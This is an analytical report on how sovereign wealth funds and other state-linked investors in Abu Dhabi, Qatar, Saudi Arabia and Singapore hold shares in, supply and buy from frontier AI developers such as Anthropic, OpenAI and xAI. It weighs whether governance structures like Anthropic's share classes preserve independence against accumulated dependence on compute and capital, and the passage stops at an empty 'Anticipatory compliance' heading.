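# State-linked investment in frontier AI developers: independence, dependence and aggregate exposure

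## State-linked investors in AI developers: who they are and what they provide

State-linked investment in AI developers is the purchase of their shares by investors that a government owns, controls or directs, or that government officials lead. These investors include sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds, and state-backed companies. In 2025 and 2026, investors from Abu Dhabi, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Singapore put money into three American frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models). The three are Anthropic, which makes Claude, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and xAI, which makes Grok and has been part of the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. A US government shareholding, which some have proposed, would also count as state-linked investment.

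Developers raise money on this scale largely to pay for compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power they need to train and run their models. Anthropic was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on compute by June 2026, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). The company at first ruled out taking money from the Gulf on national-security and moral grounds, but later reversed that decision.

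### Ownership, supply and sales

Shares are the most visible tie between a developer and a state. In February 2026, for example, GIC, an investment company owned by the Singapore government, co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic with the American investment firm Coatue (GIC, 2026).

A state-linked company may also supply a developer with compute. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI and cloud computing company, is working with OpenAI, Nvidia and others on a one-gigawatt data-centre cluster in the emirate, according to The National. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

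The state can also be a customer. In early November 2026, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, signed a multi-year agreement with OpenAI and G42 to use AI agents in production, refining, logistics and trading, according to Habertürk's *OpenAI'ın değeri 1,25 trilyon dolar oldu* (2026). OpenAI signed other agreements in Abu Dhabi at about the same time, with parties including the emirate's government and sovereign investors, according to Lee's *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (2026).

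Large purchases often take the form of an offtake contract, in which a buyer commits in advance to purchase a set amount of output, in this case AI services or data-centre capacity. Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) reports, for example, that the AI cloud company Nebius has a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 megawatts at a planned Saudi campus, half of the site's initial capacity. If the parties sign a binding version, the campus will have a committed buyer before it opens. The state-linked company is the seller in this deal, but it can also be the buyer, as it is in other deals.

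These ties matter because they may affect a developer's independence, meaning its ability to withstand the consequences of decisions that an investor, supplier or customer dislikes. Dependence is reliance on another party for something important that is hard to replace. Suppose a developer refuses to sell a model to a foreign interior ministry, and the country's sovereign fund sells its 1% holding in protest. Other investors buy the shares and the developer carries on. Now suppose the same country also hosts a fifth of the developer's compute, and no other supplier will have spare chips for a year. The refusal could then leave the developer without the compute it needs for its next model, even though the fund's holding was still only 1%.

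One company can have several ties to the same developer. HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed AI company, invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before the SpaceX merger. The two companies had already agreed in November 2025 to develop more than 500 megawatts of data-centre capacity together and to deploy Grok in Saudi Arabia (HUMAIN, 2026). A single deal can also combine investment with computing capacity. The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* (2026) cites a CNBC report, from when OpenAI was negotiating its latest funding round, that investment from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) could be paired with an agreement to secure more computing capacity there.

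### The funds and who runs them

MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, holds stakes in all three American developers. G42 and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund with about $385 billion, founded it in 2024. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother (Dina, 2026, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*). He is also a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi. In October 2026 he chaired a board meeting that reviewed MGX's investments in Anthropic and SpaceX and OpenAI's revenue growth, according to the UAE's state news agency (WAM, 2026).

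The ties overlap at G42, which co-founded one of OpenAI's regular investors and is both a partner in the Abu Dhabi cluster and a party to the ADNOC agreement.

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) is Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and manages more than $580 billion. It first invested in Anthropic in September 2025 and took part in the company's next two rounds, according to Darasha. In Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025), a person familiar with the first deal gave a commercial reason for it, saying that QIA regards large language models as an infrastructure layer for other software, much like cloud computing or mobile networks.

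Two Singaporean investors, GIC and Temasek, have backed AI developers. The government wholly owns GIC, which invests the government's reserves. Temasek is a separate investment company whose only shareholder is Singapore's Minister for Finance. Government ministers sit on GIC's board, while Temasek says its own board and managers choose its investments without government direction. Both count as state-linked because the state owns them, whether or not Temasek's account is accurate. State ownership is easy to miss in company announcements. In its Anthropic statement, GIC described itself only as "a global institutional investor".

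Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF), which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs, is connected to the developers mainly through HUMAIN. The crown prince launched HUMAIN in May 2025 as a PIF-owned company, according to *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025), an announcement now in the US Justice Department's public register of foreign agents. On 1 November 2026, PIF and the oil company Aramco announced that Aramco had taken 49% of HUMAIN, leaving PIF, previously the sole shareholder, with 51%. Aramco will contribute about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with AI and computing assets, according to *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026). The Saudi state controls both shareholders.

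### What they have invested

The total size of a funding round is a poor guide to what any one investor put in. OpenAI's round of March 2026 came to $122 billion, and OpenAI (2026) named MGX among the co-leads and Temasek among the other participants. Amazon had committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). If those commitments held, about $12 billion was left for everyone else. Individual investors supplied more than $3 billion of that, and about 25 institutions shared the remainder. Even if MGX had provided the whole remainder, it would have supplied only about 7% of the round.

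MGX invested in OpenAI's spring 2025 round, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026). Banker's *OpenAI набра 40 млрд. долара в нов кръг на финансиране* (2025) reported that the round raised $40 billion, of which $30 billion came from SoftBank. MGX, Microsoft and several American funds provided the other $10 billion.

An investor can lead a funding round without supplying much of the money. Anthropic raised $65 billion in its Series H in May 2026, and three of the four lead investors reportedly put in $2 billion each, about 3% of the total apiece, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. The same article, citing Bloomberg, reports that GIC has put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic across all its rounds, one of the few figures available for a sovereign investor.

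HUMAIN reported investing $3 billion in xAI, 15% of a $20 billion round. Semafor's *Saudi’s HUMAIN invests $3B in Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) noted that MGX and QIA had already been named as investors in the round in January. HUMAIN's xAI shares later converted into SpaceX shares. Bloomberg estimated the resulting stake at about 0.24% of the $1.25 trillion merged business, according to ServerNews' *Humain из Саудовской Аравии инвестировала $3 млрд в стартап xAI Илона Маска*.

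The amounts in OpenAI's latest round are less certain. In the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI was seeking $30 billion, several UAE funds discussed investing up to $10 billion together as a syndicate, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (2026). OpenAI later cut the target to between $15 billion and $20 billion, and on 6 November it closed a first portion of $11 billion, with MGX among the investors, as CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* reported. On the same day, TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元* relayed a report that the UAE group would probably be the largest investor in the round, with a commitment of several billion dollars, while SoftBank and Coatue were each discussing hundreds of millions. Nobody has confirmed that the UAE funds contributed the $10 billion discussed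 when the target was higher.

Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026, the most of any IPO, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. MGX, already a shareholder, bought more shares in the offering.

The table lists the rounds in which state-linked investors are known to have taken part. "Unknown" means no reliable figure is public for that investor in that round.

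| Developer | Round and date | Round total | State-linked investors | Investor's own amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Series F, September 2025 | $13bn | QIA, GIC | Unknown | Darasha; GIC |
| Anthropic | Series G, February 2026 | $30bn | GIC and MGX (both among the leads), QIA | Unknown | GIC; The National; Darasha |
| Anthropic | Series H, May 2026 | $65bn | GIC (co-lead), MGX, Temasek, QIA | Unknown; GIC's reported total across all rounds is over $4.5bn | Darasha; Asianet Newsable |
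| Anthropic | IPO, November 2026 | $81bn | MGX | Unknown | The National; The Business Times |
| OpenAI | Round at a $300bn valuation, spring 2025 | $40bn | MGX | Unknown | The National; Banker |
| OpenAI | Round at an $852bn valuation, March 2026 | $122bn | MGX (co-lead), Temasek | Unknown | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | First close of a round at a $1.25tn valuation, November 2026 | $11bn, of up to $20bn | MGX and other UAE investors | Unknown; reportedly several billion dollars for the UAE group | CNA; TMTPost |
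| xAI | Series E, January 2026 | $20bn | HUMAIN, MGX, QIA | HUMAIN $3bn; others unknown | HUMAIN; Semafor |

The list is almost certainly incomplete. Gulf News counts the March 2026 round as MGX's fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI, so MGX must have bought shares several times before. Developers' own announcements also leave investors out. Anthropic (2026) named GIC, MGX and Temasek in its Series H statement but not QIA, whose participation became public separately. The statement also omits the Abu Dhabi Investment Council, another of the emirate's investment bodies and one of Anthropic's major backers according to The National, so MGX is the only Abu Dhabi investor it names.

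### MGX's gain on Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. They were priced at $83 in the IPO and closed the first day at $97.17, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. An MGX spokesperson told The National that, at that price, the firm had an unrealised gain of roughly $20 billion on shares it still held. The gain had built up over several funding rounds. When MGX co-led the Series G in February, Anthropic was valued at $380 billion.

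MGX's stake in Anthropic must have been worth at least as much as the gain on it, which puts it at $20 billion or more, or at least 1.1% of Anthropic's market value. It was probably below 5%. The only significant shareholders Anthropic disclosed were Amazon and Alphabet, with about 14.7% and 13.7% after the offering, and holders below 5% who were not selling shares could remain unnamed, according to Asianet Newsable. These percentages don't measure voting power, because Anthropic's share classes give its founders a narrow majority of the votes.

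The share price fell by about 8.5% the following day, to roughly $88.90. That is a loss of at least $1.7 billion on a holding of at least $20 billion.

### How far MGX is a state investor

The National describes MGX as a private investment firm, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* calls it state-owned. Both descriptions have some basis because of where the firm gets its money.

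On 1 July 2026 MGX announced that it had closed its first fund, MGX Fund I, at $49 billion, above its $45 billion target. Traditional Gulf sovereign funds mostly invest government money. MGX operates more like a global asset manager, investing capital from outside investors alongside its Abu Dhabi backers, according to NDTV. MGX gave the outside investors' regions (the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe) but not their names, according to Reddy. Bloomberg reported that they included regional sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and other large institutions.

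This makes "state-linked" a matter of degree, because one party can supply the money for an investment while another controls it. Suppose, for illustration, that Abu Dhabi entities supplied $15 billion of the $49 billion. A $1 billion holding in a developer would then contain about $300 million of Abu Dhabi's money. But Abu Dhabi would control the whole holding, because the fund's managers would normally exercise all the rights that came with the shares, and they answer to a board chaired by the national security adviser.

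Outside investors may also change how MGX behaves. They expect their money back, and WAM reported that at the October meeting MGX's board discussed selling some holdings to return cash to investors early. A fund that invested only the state's money would face less pressure to do this. Pension funds in North America or Europe would also have grounds to object if MGX gave up returns to serve a foreign-policy aim, but it is not public whether their contracts give them any way to stop it.

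MGX still meets the definition of a state-linked investor because of its founders and chairman, but the outside money affects how much of each holding to attribute to Abu Dhabi. Some of that money came from other sovereign funds in the region, so one MGX stake may carry exposure to several governments in unknown proportions. MGX said the fund held 14 companies. Any stakes in developers that MGX holds outside the fund will have a different mix of money behind them.

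### Mistral and the Chinese developers

State-linked investors also back AI developers outside the United States. Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, has been a shareholder in Mistral AI, France's leading developer, since Mistral's first funding round in 2023. Bpifrance, Mistral and Abu Dhabi's MGX also plan to develop up to 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity in France through a joint venture, Campus AI, and Mistral will get priority access to it, according to Gulf News.

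In China, the easiest state holdings to trace belong to local governments. Investment companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu bought into Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, in March 2025. There is less evidence about state holdings in MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. In October 2026, DeepSeek was close to completing a $12 billion round, according to Nairametrics, but the report did not name the investors, so the size of any state share is unknown.

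## The case that minority state investment leaves developers independent

Developers that sell shares to state-linked funds describe the arrangement as ordinary finance, and so do the funds. On this view, the funds hold small stakes without board seats, and many other investors want the same shares. The funds also want a return, which a quarrel with the developer would put at risk. They therefore have little bargaining power, and the developer can refuse their requests.

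GIC's statement in the notice of Anthropic's Series H fits this account, describing its approach to investing as long-term and disciplined. MGX has a financial reason to avoid a dispute with Anthropic. It holds at least $20 billion of the company's shares, so a dispute that cut the share price by 10% would cost it at least $2 billion.

Demand for the shares is also strong. Anthropic increased the number on offer in its IPO from 825 million to about 980 million and still priced them at $83, above the original range of $70 to $78, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If one fund had stayed away, others would probably have taken its place. Even The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, which attacks the company for taking Abu Dhabi's money, says that MGX's stake is probably small and its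 influence limited because it bought in late.

### Anthropic's share classes

Anthropic is the best example for this position because its share structure gives outside investors almost no say. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits and assets |
|---|---|---|---|
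| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes, the same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on ordinary matters, including election of the other three directors | None |
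| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

Class A and Class N shares are worth the same to an investor who only wants a return, but Class N shares, which Amazon holds, carry no vote. They generally become Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so a later owner could vote them.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust uses its single Class T share to choose a majority of Anthropic's board. It has places for five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that four were in post in October 2026, including Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank. The trust has no vote on other shareholder matters.

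The founders decide those matters through Class F. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of the seven control the Class F vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Issuing more Class A stock does not reduce Class F's 50.1% of the vote. The founders also own Class A shares personally, and after the IPO these carry about 1.6% of the total vote each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO: Shares of founders and insiders before and after the offering* (2026). Together the seven have about 61% of the votes, leaving about 39% for everyone else.

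Suppose a state fund proposes that Anthropic build a data centre in the fund's home country, and every outside holder of Class A shares votes in favour. The proposal gets about 39% of the vote. Four founders who oppose it can cast the whole 50.1% against it, so it fails even if the other three founders vote their personal shares in favour.

Class A holders would matter more if the founders could not agree on how to vote the Class F share, which could happen if one founder left and the remaining six divided three against three. According to Lichtenberg, the Class F share then follows the split among the Class A votes, so Class A holders would in effect decide the question.

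The founders would lose the Class F vote if too many of them left. Once Founder LLC has had no more than two founders for 90 days running, a transition of 450 days starts, and at the end of it Anthropic redeems the Class F share for nothing, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Class A holders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. But the board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so shareholders could not replace all the directors at one annual meeting. The trust would keep its majority because Class T has no expiry date.

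Anthropic's directors have another ground for refusing an investor because the company is a public benefit corporation. Directors of this type of Delaware company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects, so a shareholder cannot insist that returns always come first.

### What a state fund could decide

MGX, QIA and GIC have not said which class of shares they hold, but it is very likely Class A. Anthropic describes Class N holders as mainly business partners, and only Class A shares were sold in the IPO, where MGX bought more.

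MGX's shares would carry about 1.4% of the vote, judging by the founders' holdings. A founder's Class A shares, about 240 million of them, carry 1.6%, and MGX's holding of at least $20 billion comes to at least 206 million shares at the first day's closing price of $97.17. If the Class F share lapsed, MGX's share of the vote would roughly double. A much larger fund, with a tenth of all Class A shares, would have only about 5% of the votes today.

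With these votes, MGX can support or oppose three of the seven directors and any proposal that goes to shareholders. It cannot appoint a director, stop the release of a model or choose where Anthropic trains its models. Delaware law generally gives a class of stock a separate vote on charter amendments that would harm that class's rights, and the Class F share would not count in such a vote. Even in that vote, MGX could block an amendment only if many other Class A holders also opposed it.

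OpenAI and SpaceX keep control from outside investors by other means. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed the for-profit company's directors and can remove them, so MGX cannot use its shares to choose the board. At SpaceX, Elon Musk holds a majority of the votes through shares with extra voting power. HUMAIN's stake, about 0.24% at the time of the merger, is negligible by comparison. The drawback of concentrated control is that an investor seeking a favour has fewer people to persuade, and at SpaceX it would need to persuade only Musk.

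### Anthropic's change of mind on Gulf money

Anthropic once treated a small state holding as a potential risk. In March 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its 8% stake in the company, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers and its executives cited national security, according to a CNBC report that The Block relayed.

That refusal did not extend to Abu Dhabi. ATIC Third International Investment Company, which the Abu Dhabi government owns, was the largest buyer when FTX sold two-thirds of its Anthropic stake, paying $500 million for about 16.7 million shares, according to Data Center Dynamics. The money went to FTX, not to Anthropic, but the sale made an Abu Dhabi state investor a shareholder more than a year before Anthropic itself decided to raise money in the Gulf.

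The decision became public in July 2025, when WIRED obtained a Slack message to staff from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, even though this would enrich "dictators". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, he was "not thrilled" about this but thought it difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He estimated that $100 billion or more in capital was available in the Middle East, and argued that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it.

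Amodei distinguished between money and infrastructure. Anthropic would look for "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" to avoid giving foreign investors leverage, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Not 'Thrilled' About It*. He still opposed large training clusters in the Gulf, arguing that authoritarian governments could use control of AI hardware to gain military power or pressure democracies. The distinction makes practical sense because a shareholder has a claim on profits and perhaps a vote, while a government with a data centre on its territory can cut off the power or seize the machines.

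In the same message, Amodei conceded that the line might not hold. According to *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025), he wrote that the implicit promise of investing in future rounds could give the funds "some soft power" and make their other requests harder to resist. He worried that Anthropic might not get the largest possible investments without agreeing to some of those requests. He also described a "race to the bottom" in which companies gain an advantage by forming ever closer ties with the region. He argued that without a common position across the industry, a company that held back would be at a significant disadvantage.

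According to The Intercept, he also expected accusations of hypocrisy and dismissed them as a communications problem. A company can be inconsistent about whose money it takes and still refuse what an investor asks for, so hypocrisy is a separate complaint from leverage. But Anthropic's ties to the region already went beyond investment. When Benzinga asked about the message, a spokesperson replied that the company also served the Middle East commercially, in line with its usage policy.

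### The argument from cash

Anthropic needs new investors much less than it did in July 2025. By 30 June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion in total and held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to prospectus figures quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in his newsletter, thezvi. Those holdings were only $9.4 billion less than the total raised. GIC's reported investment of more than $4.5 billion across all its rounds is about 3% of that total. Anthropic could have done without another investment of that size.

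Anthropic expected its IPO to add about $79.4 billion to these reserves, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. It also sold $26 billion of shares privately to a group of technology companies that included Alphabet and Nvidia. Together with the $131.8 billion it held on 30 September, these sales would bring its reserves to roughly $237 billion.

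State-linked investors contributed some of that money. Sovereign funds took part in each of Anthropic's Series F, G and H rounds, which totaled $108 billion. That was about three-quarters of everything Anthropic had raised by June, if all the money had arrived by then. Most of the sovereign funds' individual contributions are unknown, so it is hard to tell how easily Anthropic could have replaced them at the time.

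Anthropic's obligations also far exceed its reserves. It has about $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, according to The Tech Portal, almost all for computing capacity and related infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within a year. The $237 billion in reserves would cover the next year's payments more than three times over, but only about a quarter of the total. Most of the rest will have to come from revenue, which was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion at an annual rate. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter.

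The cash is therefore good evidence that Anthropic can refuse a state investor now, but weaker evidence that it could do so in 2029 or 2030. If growth stalled while the compute bills continued, the company would have to raise money again and might have less choice of investors.

### What voting control leaves open

The people who control a company's votes may still change its decisions to keep a source of money. Anthropic's change of policy on the Gulf is the clearest example. No Gulf fund could have outvoted the company's leaders in 2025, but the leaders changed the policy because they believed they needed the capital.

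The same thing could happen with smaller decisions, and it would be hard to detect. Suppose Anthropic expects a sovereign fund to invest $10 billion next year, and the company's policy staff want to publish a paper opposing chip exports to that fund's country. The fund asks for nothing, but the founders decide that the paper can wait, and it never appears. The share classes don't protect against this kind of soft power, which Amodei described, because no vote takes place.

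Amazon and Google's stakes in Anthropic also show that votes are a poor measure of leverage. Their Class N shares ordinarily carry no votes, but either company could seriously harm Anthropic because it supplies computing capacity. Anthropic has committed about $110 billion to Amazon and an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion to Google for that capacity, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*.

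Independence therefore depends largely on how the people in control respond to financial incentives. The founders have a large personal interest in the share price. At the first day's close, each founder held about 240 million shares, worth about $23 billion, although they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The trustees have no such interest, so they should be better able to resist an investor. But Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

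Anthropic's leaders have shown that they will accept some losses. In early 2026 they refused to lift restrictions on how the Pentagon could use the company's models. The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a national-security risk and barred it as a supplier, and the State and Treasury departments said they would stop using its products. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's investors disagreed about the refusal. One of them, Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital, expected it to help the company overall, but thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was right even if it did not.

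The dispute supports the case for independence, because Anthropic's leaders held to a decision that the Pentagon, a powerful customer, disliked. But Anthropic could bear the cost. Its revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, and it did not rely on the Pentagon for capital or compute. A dispute with a major source of either would be a harder test of independence.

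Defenders of state investment can reply that a stock-market listing removes most of the soft power in Amodei's example. A fund cannot withdraw the money it paid the company for its shares, and if it sells them, the buyer pays the fund and the company loses no cash. Investors in a private company often also have contractual rights, such as access to financial information or a chance to buy into later rounds, but these usually end when the company lists. The company can then raise money from thousands of investors, so one fund's promise to join the next round is worth much less. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure and that its stronger finances only increased its resolve, according to Hindustan Times.

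A large sale could still push down the share price, making employees' shares less valuable and new share issues more expensive. The threat to Anthropic is modest because MGX's minimum holding of about 206 million shares is roughly a fifth of the number investors bought in the IPO. Holders of more than 0.5% also face restrictions on selling for up to 365 days after the listing, so MGX probably could not sell most of its shares at once before November 2027.

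This reply is convincing for shares that a fund already owns in a listed company. It is less convincing when the company still negotiates with particular investors, as Anthropic did when it arranged its $26 billion private sale alongside the IPO. Anthropic could later make a similar offer to a state fund. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, and UAE investors were reportedly set to be the largest group in its latest private round, so whether they invest in the next round still matters to OpenAI.

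## The case that dependence builds up across many transactions

Critics of state-linked investment think it is a mistake to judge each deal separately. A government can own shares in a developer through one company, rent it data-centre space through another, sell it electricity through a third and buy its products through a fourth. Each company accounts for a small part of the developer's business, so no single deal looks dangerous. But if the government controls all four, a developer that upsets it could have trouble with all of them at once.

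Abu Dhabi's ties to OpenAI come closest to this description. MGX is a shareholder and ADNOC is a customer. G42, which Tech Policy Press describes as state-backed, is to fund and build the Stargate UAE cluster in Abu Dhabi. The campus that will house it should eventually reach five gigawatts. Sheikh Tahnoon, MGX's chairman, has also chaired G42.

Abu Dhabi's holdings in SpaceX are harder to see because several companies bought them over several years. According to Fortune (2026), the Abu Dhabi companies International Holding Company (IHC) and Alpha Dhabi Holding invested in SpaceX in 2022, and MGX invested in xAI's last round before the merger. Sheikh Tahnoon has also chaired IHC. Anyone checking these holdings one at a time would find three separate investors, although the same official has led at least two of them.

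It is less clear whether to add Kingdom Holding's xAI shares to HUMAIN's when measuring the Saudi state's exposure. Kingdom Holding, which invested in December 2024 alongside the Qatari and Omani sovereign funds, belongs mostly to a Saudi prince, Alwaleed bin Talal.

A shareholder can also become a developer's landlord without dealing with the developer. In October 2025 MGX joined a group that agreed to buy Aligned Data Centres, a large American operator, for about $40 billion, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX touts participation in Anthropic's $65bn Series H funding* (2026). If Aligned leased a building to Anthropic, MGX would own part of both the tenant and the landlord, but the lease would probably not name MGX.

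Some critics make the same argument about whole countries. In *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) argued that the United States, having freed itself from dependence on the region's oil, should not come to depend on the region for AI. Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said in May 2026 that Gulf states were trying to make themselves indispensable to the AI industry by offering capital and energy (Bhakta, 2026). The critics worry that such partners would be hard to replace.

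Senators have also added up the UAE's deals, in their case to measure its influence on the US government. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, they request a hearing on Sheikh Tahnoon's reported stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, and argue that the stake compounds earlier concerns about an investment by MGX. A timeline by the committee's minority staff puts a $2 billion deal involving MGX, World Liberty and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance less than a week before the Treasury announced faster approvals for some foreign investors. But according to the same timeline, the UAE had wanted faster approvals for a long time, so the timing could be a coincidence. A list of ties can show how much a government has to bargain with, but other evidence is needed to show that it got something in return.

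### Criticism of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI

In June 2026 Sam Biddle of The Intercept accused Anthropic of a double standard on authoritarian governments. The previous month, Anthropic had published a policy paper arguing that democracies must lead in AI, ahead of governments such as China's. The paper described how the Chinese Communist Party uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents and hack foreign governments, but did not mention that Abu Dhabi, which Biddle called a repressive dictatorship, owned part of Anthropic. Biddle concluded that the company was as "calculating and ethically flexible" as its competitors. Anthropic declined to comment, and MGX did not respond.

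The omission has at least two possible explanations. The paper was about competition with China, so it didn't need to discuss the UAE. MGX also bought more Anthropic shares in the same month, which gave Anthropic a reason not to embarrass it. The article has no evidence for choosing between these explanations. It also concerns only one kind of tie, a shareholding that Biddle thought was probably small. It is therefore better evidence of inconsistency than of accumulated dependence.

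Critics of OpenAI have concentrated on Stargate UAE, which the company presented as a way to spread democratic AI. Computer Weekly found experts sceptical of that claim. MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI’s “Stargate UAE” Sparks Debate Over AI, Democracy, and Authoritarianism* cited Freedom House and Human Rights Watch on the UAE's repression of dissent, and quoted a critic who expected the country's limits on speech to apply to OpenAI too. This is a stronger point about independence than the one against Anthropic, because a company with equipment and staff in a country has to obey that country's laws, whatever share of the company its government owns.

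xAI's critics worry about what else its parent company does. Boing Boing objected that a Saudi-backed investor now part-owns the company that launches American national-security satellites and runs the Starlink network in war zones. HUMAIN's stake in the merged company is tiny, so its planned data centre with xAI is probably the more important tie. That project was already part of a larger political relationship when Elon Musk announced it. He did so at a US-Saudi investment forum where President Trump and the Saudi crown prince were both due to speak, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025).

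In February 2026, two Democratic senators asked the Pentagon to find out whether Chinese investors owned any of SpaceX, The American Bazaar reported. They were responding to media reports and court testimony suggesting that investors linked to China had bought shares through companies in the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands, according to Crypto News Navigator. If so, SpaceX's list of registered shareholders would understate China's exposure, because nobody can add up holdings without knowing who ultimately owns them.

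### How dependence becomes power

The critics' argument relies on a theory of power that the American sociologist Richard Emerson set out in the 1960s. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power is a property of a relationship and that nobody is simply "powerful" in general. A depends on B more when A badly wants something that B can provide, and less when A can get it elsewhere. The cost of going elsewhere counts too. B's power over A is the amount of resistance from A that B could overcome, and Emerson set it equal to A's dependence on B:

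P(B over A) = D(A on B)

If a developer badly needs computing capacity and only one government can provide it soon, that government has power over the developer even if it never uses that power.

In Emerson's theory, this power can extend beyond the thing that A needs. In one of his examples, a person who depends on someone for love and respect gets drawn into crime. A government that supplies computing capacity could likewise ask for something unrelated to computing, such as less public criticism or a model for its police. The theory also allows a group to count as one actor, so a government's companies can count as a single party, provided they act together.

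Several ties to one government can make a developer more dependent than the same number of ties spread among several governments. Suppose a developer rents capacity in two Gulf data centres, one Qatari and one Emirati. If the Qatari operator refuses to renew the developer's lease, the Emirati one may have room. But if one government controls both operators, the developer could lose both data centres at once.

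In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied similar reasoning to companies. They argued that a company depends more on a supplier when the resource is more important, the supplier has more discretion over who gets it, and there are fewer alternatives. A resource can be important because the company uses a lot of it, but also because the company needs it, even if it makes up little of the company's spending. A data centre's backup generators might cost far less than its chips, for example, but without them a power cut would stop every chip in the building.

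The main difference between shares and data centres is how much discretion the supplier keeps. A fund has no discretion over money it has already invested, but a landlord can decide who gets the next building and, if the contract allows, who stays in the current one. On this theory, a small data-centre agreement can create more dependence than a large shareholding.

The economist Albert Hirschman studied how states use such dependence in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). His main case was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. By the late 1930s Germany was taking more than half of Bulgaria's exports, but Bulgaria supplied only a small percentage of Germany's imports. If the trade stopped, Germany could replace Bulgarian tobacco or do without it, whereas Bulgaria would lose most of its export income until it found other buyers. Germany could therefore use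 the threat of stopping to influence Bulgaria even while trade continued.

Hirschman thought a state could increase this influence by making its trade hard to redirect. Germany often paid more than the world price, so its suppliers would have earned less by selling elsewhere. The exporters who profited had a reason to press their governments for good relations with Germany. A Gulf state could have a similar effect by offering a developer unusually cheap electricity. The developer would plan its budget around a price that no other country could match, and its infrastructure team would have a reason to oppose anything that might upset that state.

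Germany bought most of Bulgaria's exports, but no Gulf government is known to provide most of any leading American developer's capital, compute or revenue. Hirschman's theory predicts that a government would have much less influence at those lower shares, unless the developer would need a long time to replace what it lost.

### Anticipatory compliance

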